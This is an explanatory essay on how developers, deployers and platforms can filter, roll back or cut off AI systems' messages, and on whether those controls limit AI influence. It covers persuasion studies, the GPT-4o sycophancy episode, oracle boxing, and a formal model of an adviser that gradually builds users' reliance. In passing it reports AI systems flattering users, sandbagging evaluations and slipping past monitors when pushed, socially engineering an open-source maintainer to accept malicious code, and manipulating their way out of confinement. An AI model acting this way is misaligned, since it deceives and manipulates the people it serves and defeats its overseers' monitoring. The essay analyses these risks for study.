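# Developer and platform control over AI systems' communication channels as a limit on their influence

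## How an AI system's messages reach people, and who can stop them

An AI system that produces language, such as a chatbot, affects the world largely through the people who read its output. Several organisations usually stand between the system and those readers. A developer trains the model and often runs it, another business may build a product on it, and a social media platform may carry that product's posts. Each of them can block or alter the messages it handles, or cut them off entirely. These powers matter to a debate about whether AI systems could gain influence over society and how hard it would be to take that influence away.

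*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI system called Emma, who has a mind much like an adult human's but no right to vote, own property or enter contracts of her own accord. Today's AI systems lack these rights too, but those that can talk can influence people who have them. A conversation could change how someone votes or how a company director spends a budget. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and counts some AI systems as actors in society already, because they wield power over its outcomes.

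There is now good evidence on how much conversation alone can influence people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a later experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by about 21 pence over a control conversation, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

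The researchers told the systems what to argue for, so these results measure how well the systems can persuade, not what they would try to do without instructions. They also paid people to take part in the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues add that being persuasive does not give a system unlimited reach, because platforms and messaging services still use authentication and verification to control access. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how a system's messages reach people.

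### The path of a message

Suppose a charity wants an automated agent that answers people's questions on a social media platform and asks them to donate. The charity has no model of its own, so it pays to use a developer's.

A computer produces each reply by combining the question with the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The only copies of a hosted model's weights are on computers that the developer controls or contracts for, so the developer can intercept every output or stop the computers. It can also retrain the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI uses trained refusals as one defence against misuse for hacking, alongside separate classifiers and methods for detecting misuse after it happens.

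Along with the question, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the deployer (here, the charity). The charity's prompt might tell the model to be polite, ask for money only once and never invent a statistic. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an order of authority for such instructions, in which neither deployers nor users can override the company's hard rules. A system prompt is quick to rewrite because it is only text, but it works only as far as the model follows it. OpenAI concedes that its models in use do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

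The next control is the output classifier, a separate model that checks what the first model is about to send and can block or redirect it. In the simplest case, the check happens once, at the end. OpenAI, for example, screens each finished picture from its image generator before the user sees it. A spoken conversation has no finished product to hold back, so for its voice models OpenAI runs checks during the conversation. The system can steer or interrupt a response, play a safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. Agents that browse the web or run programs need their actions monitored as well as their words. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all the tool-using work that outside customers give its model GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring system can pause or end an activity if it detects signs of serious misalignment. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's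 Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits this may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The reply now leaves the developer's computers. If the reader had been using the developer's own app, the path would end here, and the developer would have had every control along it. The charity's agent instead uses an API, a connection through which one company's software sends text to a model and gets the answer back. The developer can cut off the charity's access to the API, but it cannot follow the text to wherever the charity puts it. The charity can add its own filter, require a staff member to approve each reply, or shut the agent down.

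In this case the charity posts the reply on a platform, a service such as X, Reddit or Instagram where people publish messages. The platform can delete the reply, suspend the account or require a label marking it as automated. Unlike the developer, the platform can see how the account behaves towards thousands of readers. But it has no access to the model's weights or system prompt, and often cannot tell whose model wrote the text.

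Once someone reads the message, only the reader can stop it, by ignoring it. A reader who pastes it into a family group chat relays it through a new channel that no company on the path controls.

Control is often divided in this way even when a product looks like a single thing. Lange (2026) points out in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that what users experience as one AI companion is typically a combination of models, system prompts, safety filters, memory and routing, sometimes from different companies. Lange sees each part as another place where the provider can intervene. Some parts may also be run by organisations that see only a fragment of what is going on.

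### The reply as an argument

Spelled out, the reply to the worry has five premises. Each has its own way of failing.

1. The model's output reaches people only through the channels on this path. Human relays defeat this premise, because they carry the text to places where neither the developer nor the original platform has any say.
2. Someone other than the model controls each channel and can close it. Published weights defeat this one: anybody can download and run a copy, and the developer has no switch that reaches it.
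3. The controllers notice harmful influence. They may not, if a user's reliance on the system grows slowly through messages that each look harmless, or if several AI systems act together and each controller sees only its own.
4. The controllers are willing and able to act in time. Developer capture defeats this premise. It is a state in which those who hold the controls serve an interest, their own or another's, that keeps them from using the controls as a check.
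5. Closing the channel ends the influence. It does not where beliefs, habits or decisions outlast the conversation that produced them.

If all five conditions hold, harmful influence lasts only until a controller decides to end it. The argument depends on every one of them. If, for illustration, each held independently in nine cases out of ten, all five would hold in about six out of ten. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, though. A company that profits from its product's influence over users has little reason to measure or limit that influence, so the same incentive may well keep it from both noticing harm and acting on it.

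Misbehavior has become more difficult to notice in at least one respect. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. This finding concerns what monitors would miss rather than how Astra usually behaves. It was acting under instruction, and in OpenAI's alignment tests it was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. Slow influence is also hard to notice, because there may be no single bad message to catch. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) uses a formal model to show that every message can pass a check while the user's reliance keeps rising. Oberman also observes that the people who would limit AI influence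 use AI themselves.

*The Digital Gorilla* describes how institutions that have built their work around an AI system find it easier to keep modifying the system than to rethink the work without it. A developer can turn off such a system as easily as any other, but may be less willing to because customers will object much more.

The claim that closing the channel ends the influence holds up fairly well, at least for single conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had faded on its own from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give. An older forum essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, suggests that a persuader could get around this fading by becoming the adviser people trust most, so that they come back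 before the effect wears off. On that account, lasting influence depends on repeated contact, and a developer who cuts the contact can weaken it substantially. Cutting contact does not reverse what people have already done, such as donating money, voting or signing a contract.

### A banned person and a switched-off model

When a platform bans someone, they lose their account but keep their opinions and contacts. They can start again on another platform the same day, and nobody at the first platform can edit what they say there.

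Lange describes three powers that the provider of an AI companion holds together: it determines how the system responds, it can change those responses without the system's consent or resistance, and it can end the system's existence as something to talk to. People have partial versions of these powers over one another, as an employer does over someone's behaviour at work, but Lange argues that no outsider holds all three over a person. Lange is concerned for users, who grow attached to something that a company can rewrite overnight. The argument that developer control limits an AI system's influence relies on the same power. When a developer stops the machines that run a hosted model, every app, account and agent that uses the model stops sending messages at the same time.

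That holds only if the developer is the one acting. If a platform suspends the charity's account, the charity is in much the same position as the banned person, because the model still answers everywhere else and the charity can try to register a new account. Microsoft had the developer's stronger form of control when it took its own chatbot Tay offline in 2016. But even if a developer shuts a model off completely, the task somebody gave it remains. The charity could connect its agent to a rival developer's model, keep the system prompt and donor list, and carry on the next day.

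Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, doubt that AI systems are easier to control than people. Although we can program AI systems and cannot program each other to be honest, they argue, people have had thousands of years to learn one another's failings and to build laws, social norms and markets around them, and nobody has comparable experience with AI. They also examine bans, compulsory identification of AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and find none of them foolproof. Their doubt applies more to getting a model to converse well than to turning it off, which requires much less understanding of the model.

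### Oracles, and the reader who acts on the answer

The hope that an AI system will be safe if it can only talk is older than today's chatbots. Researchers called such a system an oracle, a name that the forum LessWrong credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers an oracle that acts in the world only by answering questions, and examines how its operators might confine it physically ("boxing") and control its goals. The paper finds considerable difficulties even with so narrow a system, some of which arise because an oracle could exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people questioning it.

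Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, object that even a perfectly boxed AI system can still affect the world through its answers. A capable enough oracle might flatter, bribe or blackmail people into giving it more control, or give advice whose distant consequences include its own release. The paper proposes redesigning the question-and-answer arrangement so that manipulation would either gain the oracle nothing or be impossible to express.

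The first design is the counterfactual oracle. Its operators ask it to predict some quantity F, and it gives an answer o. Usually they switch it off at once, with no reward, and only afterwards read the answer. Occasionally, with a small probability, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system then waits to see how F turns out and scores the prediction. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 when the answer stays unread and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score when o equals the expected value of F. Only unread answers pay, so the oracle gains nothing by slanting an answer to sway a reader. The drawback is that it forecasts a world in which nobody heard the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error went to zero for the unread predictions. It did not for the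 published ones, because in the simulation a published prediction changed the profit it was about.

The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, in the extreme case yes or no. The danger is that answers can be combined. Two oracles limited to five bits each can together deliver a ten-bit message that no one has judged safe, and a single oracle that optimizes its reward over many questions can do the same by spreading the message across its answers.

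Commercial chatbots differ from both designs. People read their answers straight away, and *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that developers who train on simple customer feedback will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear. The bandwidth isn't low either. The AI systems in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged 294 words a reply and began replying almost instantly. The team also limited AI to replies of around 50 words after a delay of about a minute and a half, roughly the pace of the human debaters. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had trained against the AI. Anyone who runs a channel could impose such a limit without closing it, which would remove AI's advantage over skilled people but leave it as persuasive as the best of them.

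### Four questions for any case

The premises turn into questions that one can put to a particular system, such as the charity's agent.

1. Which channels can anyone close? The API connection and the social media account, certainly. Screenshots of the agent's replies, no. If the charity had downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, there would be no API connection for the developer to cut.
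2. Who can close them? The developer can silence this model for every deployer at once, the charity can stop its own agent, and the platform can remove one account. It matters whether any of them could do the job alone, or whether they would have to cooperate.
3. What would prompt them to? A false statistic in a public reply may bring complaints within hours. A donor who has gradually stopped making decisions without the agent may never complain, and the charity, whose income is rising, has no obvious reason to look into it.
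4. What continues afterwards? Most of the change of mind from one conversation will probably fade within months. The donations will not come back, copied replies will keep circulating, and the charity may have another developer's model running behind the same account by the end of the week.

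## Filtering, rolling back and retraining a hosted model

The developer behind the charity's agent has several options short of cutting the charity off. It can rewrite the model's instructions, filter its replies, limit what it remembers, go back to an earlier version or train it again. The product keeps running, so customers lose less, and the developer can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a shutdown. One unusually well-documented use of these controls followed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

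### Five controls, roughly from fastest to slowest

A new system prompt takes effect as soon as the developer's servers start using it. OpenAI released one on a Sunday night, and xAI has also changed the prompt to correct its chatbot Grok. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so tendencies learned in training remain and may reappear in a long or insistent conversation. Because the same text goes into every conversation, a crude instruction can also affect responses that were fine. For example, a model told never to flatter may stop telling people when their work is good. The developer can check an edit quickly by running the same test questions under the old and new prompts, provided it has questions that trigger the fault.

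An output classifier also leaves the model unchanged, but it blocks some of its replies. Switching on an existing classifier, or making it stricter, can be nearly as quick as editing a prompt. A new one takes longer, because someone has to collect examples of the bad output and test the classifier on them. Anthropic added a new one before Claude Fable 5 returned to public use. The number of useful answers lost for each bad one caught depends heavily on how rare the bad output is. Suppose that one reply in a thousand is manipulative, and that a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 replies, it blocks 90 manipulative ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so users lose about 22 good answers for each bad one caught. Nobody knows the real rates until people read samples of what the classifier blocked and what it let through. Misses are harder to find than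 false alarms, because in this example only about one in 10,000 of the replies that got through is manipulative.

Limits on memory or session length reduce how much of a user's history the model can use. A developer can change these product settings quickly, but users will notice, because they will have to repeat information and the model may lose context partway through a long task. The benefit is uncertain. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. A developer could test for one by switching memory off for a random group of users and comparing their conversations with everyone else's.

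A rollback puts an earlier version of the model back in service. OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours, a pace the company said was needed to keep the service stable, so a rollback can easily be faster than building a new classifier. The developer knows how the earlier version behaves because the public has already used it. A rollback removes any improvements in the newer version along with the fault, and it does not fix a fault that the earlier version shared.

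Retraining is the only one of the five that changes what the model has learned. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning. In that stage the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, roughly one every ten weeks. Retraining can remove a fault without blocking any answers, but it can also introduce another elsewhere, so the developer has to repeat all its tests, including those for behaviour it did not mean to change. OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 began with this kind of update.

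### The April 2025 update

OpenAI combined several candidate improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer scores higher. If the two are averaged with equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.75 and the honest one 0.70, so training begins to favour flattery although nobody asked for it.

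In its first account, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A critical commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called that explanation "paper thin". The second account is much more specific, particularly about why the company's checks failed. OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with direct harm by malicious users.

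OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get good ones. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well.

OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model, came closer to identifying the problem. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

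The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and started the rollback on Monday, so the episode lasted about five days. OpenAI said the prompt change mitigated much of the harm, but gave no figure in either of its accounts.

Five days is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations and received "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

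The conditions for noticing were also about as good as they get. The change was sudden, it reached everyone at once, and users could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had talked to the week before. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points to reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions that predate the update. The rollback could not have fixed those, because it restored a version from the same period. (Some users later fought to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it.)

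OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. The commitment to block launches does the most to fix what went wrong in April, since testers' doubts would now count formally. It still depends on someone at the company being willing to hold back a product that users like.

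### Why persuasion is harder to filter than weapon instructions

Persuasion is harder to filter than instructions for making a nerve agent. Those instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a classifier can recognize them from the text alone, but a persuasive message may be true, polite and exactly what the user requested.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can weigh, from manipulation, which gets around their capacity to reason. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws much the same line and warns that people often confuse the two. A filter may be unable to tell them apart from the message alone. Suppose a user asks whether to start investing, and the assistant replies that shares have often beaten savings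 accounts over long periods. That is ordinary advice unless the assistant has secret instructions to sell a particular fund, and the words are the same in either case. A developer can look for such instructions in a deployer's system prompt, but a goal that the model picked up in training is not written down anywhere.

Filtering out whatever persuades best would also make the system much less useful, because it could mean removing facts. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI replies persuaded people mainly by being rich in facts. Personalization had only small effects in those experiments, although another study found larger ones.

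Models can also use persuasion in tasks where nobody is looking for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to be solving a cybersecurity challenge. Without permission, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such a message can look like any other volunteer's, and the evidence that it is harmful is in the code.

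Filtering and trained refusal are easier when the topic of a request shows that it is harmful. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for things like radicalization. In their August 2025 tests, Kowal and colleagues found that leading models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial or conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. By February 2026, newer GPT and Claude models agreed to almost none of the extreme requests. So developers can get a model to refuse when someone asks it to recruit for a terrorist group. When an assistant nudges a lonely user to rely on it, the conversation contains much less that a classifier could detect.

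### Measuring manipulation in conversation

One approach is to count manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds or chose between two food supplements. They then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

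The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal. With some participants they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and with others they told it not to deceive. A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet on policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act. The version told to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing beliefs about the investment and reverse more people's choice of supplement.

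Some tactics may even backfire. People tended to change less in the model's direction in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear, and more in those that maligned other groups. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. A filter that blocked every reply containing a tactic would have stopped 8.8% of the replies from the version told not to deceive, with no assurance that the other 91.2% would persuade any less. The filter might still be worth having if, as Akbulut and colleagues argue, trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs them even when it fails.

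The other approach is to measure how far beliefs move and test whether software can predict the change. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, built the Puppet benchmark at MIT and Carnegie Mellon. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. There were six conditions: the model had a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none, each with or without a profile of the user. One harmful aim was to make the user more dependent on the assistant.

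Shen and colleagues scored all the conversations using prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Almost none of the scores tracked how much beliefs changed. Correlations for tests of deception and manipulation were mostly within 0.05 of zero. The highest correlation was 0.137, for a general rating of persuasiveness.

Language models did better when the team asked them to predict each person's final rating. Their correlations with the actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o the highest. GPT-4o's predictions still missed by 14.3 points on average. The average participant moved a little under 16 points up or down, so guessing "no change" for everyone would have been only slightly less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B did worse than that guess when it had no profile of the user, missing by 16.6 points. The four models tested are old, and current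 ones may well predict better.

Neither kind of measure is good enough to filter individual replies. A filter has to decide before the user reads the message, whereas the Puppet predictions used the finished conversation and the person's own rating from before it began. Even an accurate prediction would not show that a reply should be blocked, since good advice changes minds too. Shen and colleagues recommend auditing a system's effect on beliefs, which is a more realistic use. If a developer applied the same predictor to thousands of conversations with an old and a new version of a system, many of the individual errors would average out and a large shift might show. Consistent errors would remain, though. Llama, for instance, overestimated belief change most when the assistant had a harmful aim.

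Puppet also recorded beliefs only immediately after a single conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Outside researchers mostly lack access to the developers' conversation records that could improve this understanding.

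### What developers test before release

Google includes manipulation in its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, causing severe harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls research on such risks nascent and says the threshold may change. The framework covers only harmful outcomes, so a manipulative reply that fails or does only slight damage would not count.

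Testing for harmful manipulation has become a substantial part of a release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a longer section on harmful manipulation than on cyberattacks, and it covers testing by outside organizations. But in the chapter on safeguards against misuse, the tests of how much the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack appear under only two headings, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, with none for manipulation.

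A capability threshold also does not measure whether a model will refuse a request. Google ran its manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro, and Kowal and colleagues found that the model complied with almost all their persuasion requests, even on extreme topics. They did not need a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

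## Why checking each message can miss growing reliance

Someone who starts using an assistant for driving directions may check the first few routes against a map. Because the routes are usually right, the person stops checking, and a year later follows every turn and could not find the way alone. Output classifiers and pre-release tests could easily miss this change because they mostly judge one reply or one conversation, and no single direction did any harm. Oberman uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of an adviser that can only talk.

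### How the model works

In each round, the adviser sends a message recommending an action, and the person either takes that action or does what they would have done anyway. Reliance is the probability that they follow the recommendation. At 0 the adviser has no influence, and at 1 it has as much influence as if it were acting directly.

The messages also change reliance, according to this rule:

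next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance).

Here δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly a message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, while a plain answer has an η of zero. Growth slows as reliance rises, because less independence remains to lose. For example, if reliance is 0.20 and a message has an η of 0.01, reliance rises to 0.208 when nothing fades but falls to 0.198 when 5% fades.

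In Oberman's model, an adviser tries to get as much approval from the user as it can by choosing between two kinds of message. Answering gets the most approval now but builds no reliance. Cultivating builds reliance, but the message is slightly less useful, so it gets c less approval. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round. By cultivating, the adviser therefore gives up some approval now to raise it later.

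Whether it pays depends on the adviser's patience, γ, a number between 0 and 1. Approval one round from now counts γ times as much as approval today, approval two rounds from now γ² times as much, and so on. Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message costs c and brings in αη in the next round, then a little less each round as reliance fades. The discounted gains add up to αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)). Setting that sum equal to c gives the patience at which the message just pays for itself:

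γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

At or below γ*, the adviser does best by always answering. Above it, cultivating pays at first, but each further message builds less reliance than the one before. If nothing fades, the next message stops being worth its cost when reliance reaches

1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ).

Oberman proves that the best plan in that case is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches this stopping level, and then to answer forever. Someone who inspected only the messages sent after that point would find no cultivation.

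### The example in numbers

In the paper's example, a person chooses between a hard task they value and an easier one. Without the adviser, they would choose the hard task every time. The adviser's answers and its cultivating messages both recommend the easier task. The settings are α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01, δ = 0 and γ = 0.95.

Cultivating reliance is worthwhile for the adviser because its patience, 0.95, is above the threshold of 0.1 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.909. The first cultivating message lowers its payoff by 0.1 and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. That adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, which is worth 0.19 after discounting, nearly twice the initial loss. The adviser stops cultivating when reliance reaches 1 − (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.95), or about 0.474.

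After n cultivating messages, reliance is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It first passes the stopping level with the 64th message. By then the person can count on doing the task they value in only about 53% of rounds, although no message raised reliance by more than one percentage point.

Suppose something resets reliance to zero at regular intervals. A cultivating message is then worthwhile only if the extra approval it brings before the next reset exceeds the 0.1 lost by sending it. In a 15-round session, the 14 rounds after the first message bring 0.097 in extra approval, which is slightly too little. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, which is enough. The break-even point is about 15.6 rounds.

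This looks like a cliff edge, but very little happens just beyond it. In a 16-round session only the first cultivating message pays. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Rounds between resets | Cultivating messages that pay | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No resets | 64 | 47% |

These settings illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real chatbot. The result also depends on how quickly reliance fades. If more than about 4.7% of it faded each round, the threshold would rise above 0.95 and this adviser would never cultivate reliance.

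### What a launch check, a cap and a reset each limit

Oberman's launch check certifies that reliance is low when the system goes into use. It also requires that no message shift the person's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. No message can fail this second test, because a message changes behaviour only when the person follows it, and reliance is the probability that they do. In the example, every message passes while reliance climbs from 0 to 47%.

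This is partly because the allowance in Oberman's test grows with reliance. A stricter developer could hold every message to the level measured at launch. But a message can also build reliance while recommending what the person already planned to do, for instance by praising their choice of route and offering to plan tomorrow's. Such a message would pass any limit on how far advice may change behaviour.

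The theorem does not cover developers who keep measuring reliance after launch, and a rise of 47 points should be easy to spot. But asking users how much they rely on a model may not be enough. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 people ran their chat histories through a tool that counted how often they had asked a chatbot for a judgment or decision on a personal matter. The counts were higher than they had estimated. Developers of hosted models hold such histories for all their users.

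A cap is a fixed limit on reliance that nothing in the conversation can change. It protects what Oberman calls the person's guarantee, meaning how well they can still do no matter what the adviser says. In the example, a 10% cap ensures that the person can do the valued task in at least 90% of rounds. The general bound is much weaker. It limits the loss to the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is patience. At a patience of 0.95, a 10% cap gives a bound of 40, although the most anyone could lose is 20, so the bound is informative only for caps below 5%. The adviser still has a reason to cultivate reliance until it reaches the cap. Somebody also has to enforce the cap, perhaps an employer who makes staff take a share of their decisions before they see the AI's advice.

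For judging developer control, the guarantee is a more useful measure than whether anything has gone wrong so far, because it indicates how much damage the adviser could do if an update changed its behaviour. The guarantee falls as reliance grows, even if the adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. Oberman treats this fall as a loss, following the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. A driver who cares only about arriving on time may reasonably disagree.

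If sessions are short enough, periodic resets remove an AI adviser's incentive to cultivate a user's trust. But resets don't limit the adviser's influence within a session, and someone who already trusts it may follow its advice from the first message.

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but in the model it returns the person's reliance to an earlier level. The larger practical problem is that a developer can wipe only the chatbot's memory. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. Across all groups, closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points a session and willingness to take its advice by 0.08. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier sessions made no significant difference to either rate. The study had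 no group that stayed away from chatbots, so some of the rise may come from answering the same questions five days running. Still, it provides no evidence that wiping the software's memory returns people to where they started. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, also found over four weeks that a chatbot's memory mostly made no difference.

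Neither a cap nor a reset undoes what has already happened, because both change only how much future advice counts. Oberman shows this with a person who starts in a good situation and can follow a message into a bad one they can't reverse, as when someone sells a house on an assistant's advice. Suppose the cap is 1% and the adviser recommends the sale in every round. The chance that the person still has the house after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though the cap was never exceeded. Resetting reliance to zero after the sale would not reverse it.

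The model leaves out a similar problem, the loss of skill. A driver who has forgotten how to navigate does not regain the skill when reliance returns to zero. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies of repeated AI use have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason without it.

### Does reliance start low and grow?

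In the example, the user doesn't rely on the adviser at all at first. Real users seem to start with much more reliance. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter, such as their health or career, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, though some of them might have done the same thing anyway.

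Jones, Wong and colleagues tracked reliance from one conversation to the next in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. When an assistant that was always right disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth. For an assistant that was always wrong, the figure fell from 56% to 35%.

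This adjustment disappeared when participants did not learn the correct answers. Across the experiments without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

Oberman's rule deliberately has no term for mistakes, because its guarantee is meant to hold however good or bad the advice is. But the rule leaves out a safeguard that seems to work, promptly showing users how the advice turned out. This safeguard suits driving directions better than advice about careers or relationships, where the outcome may take years to appear and have many causes.

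The best evidence on dependence in ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated dependence as severe when a user could not function without the assistant. In one group of conversations, users asked things like whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running into message limits. Severe dependence occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have over 10,000 such conversations daily.

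Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could identify a user who says they cannot get through the day without Claude. They could not identify the kind of user in Oberman's model, who slowly stops deciding things alone over a year and never mentions it.

### Is reliance one number?

Oberman concedes that a single number simplifies reliance, since trust varies by subject and habits vary by task. Whether reliance grew in the donated chat histories, which contain 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, depends on the measure. Among each person's subjective personal questions, the odds that they asked for a verdict or a decision, rather than for help thinking it through, rose by about 40% a year. Such requests stayed flat as a share of everything people typed, partly because people asked the AI to write fewer personal messages for them.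 The total number of messages doubled each year. The 52 volunteers already used chatbots for personal matters, so they may not be typical.

People can also depend on a tool without trusting it. About half of the software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) said they often or very often turned to language models before documentation or colleagues, but most were cautious about using the output directly.

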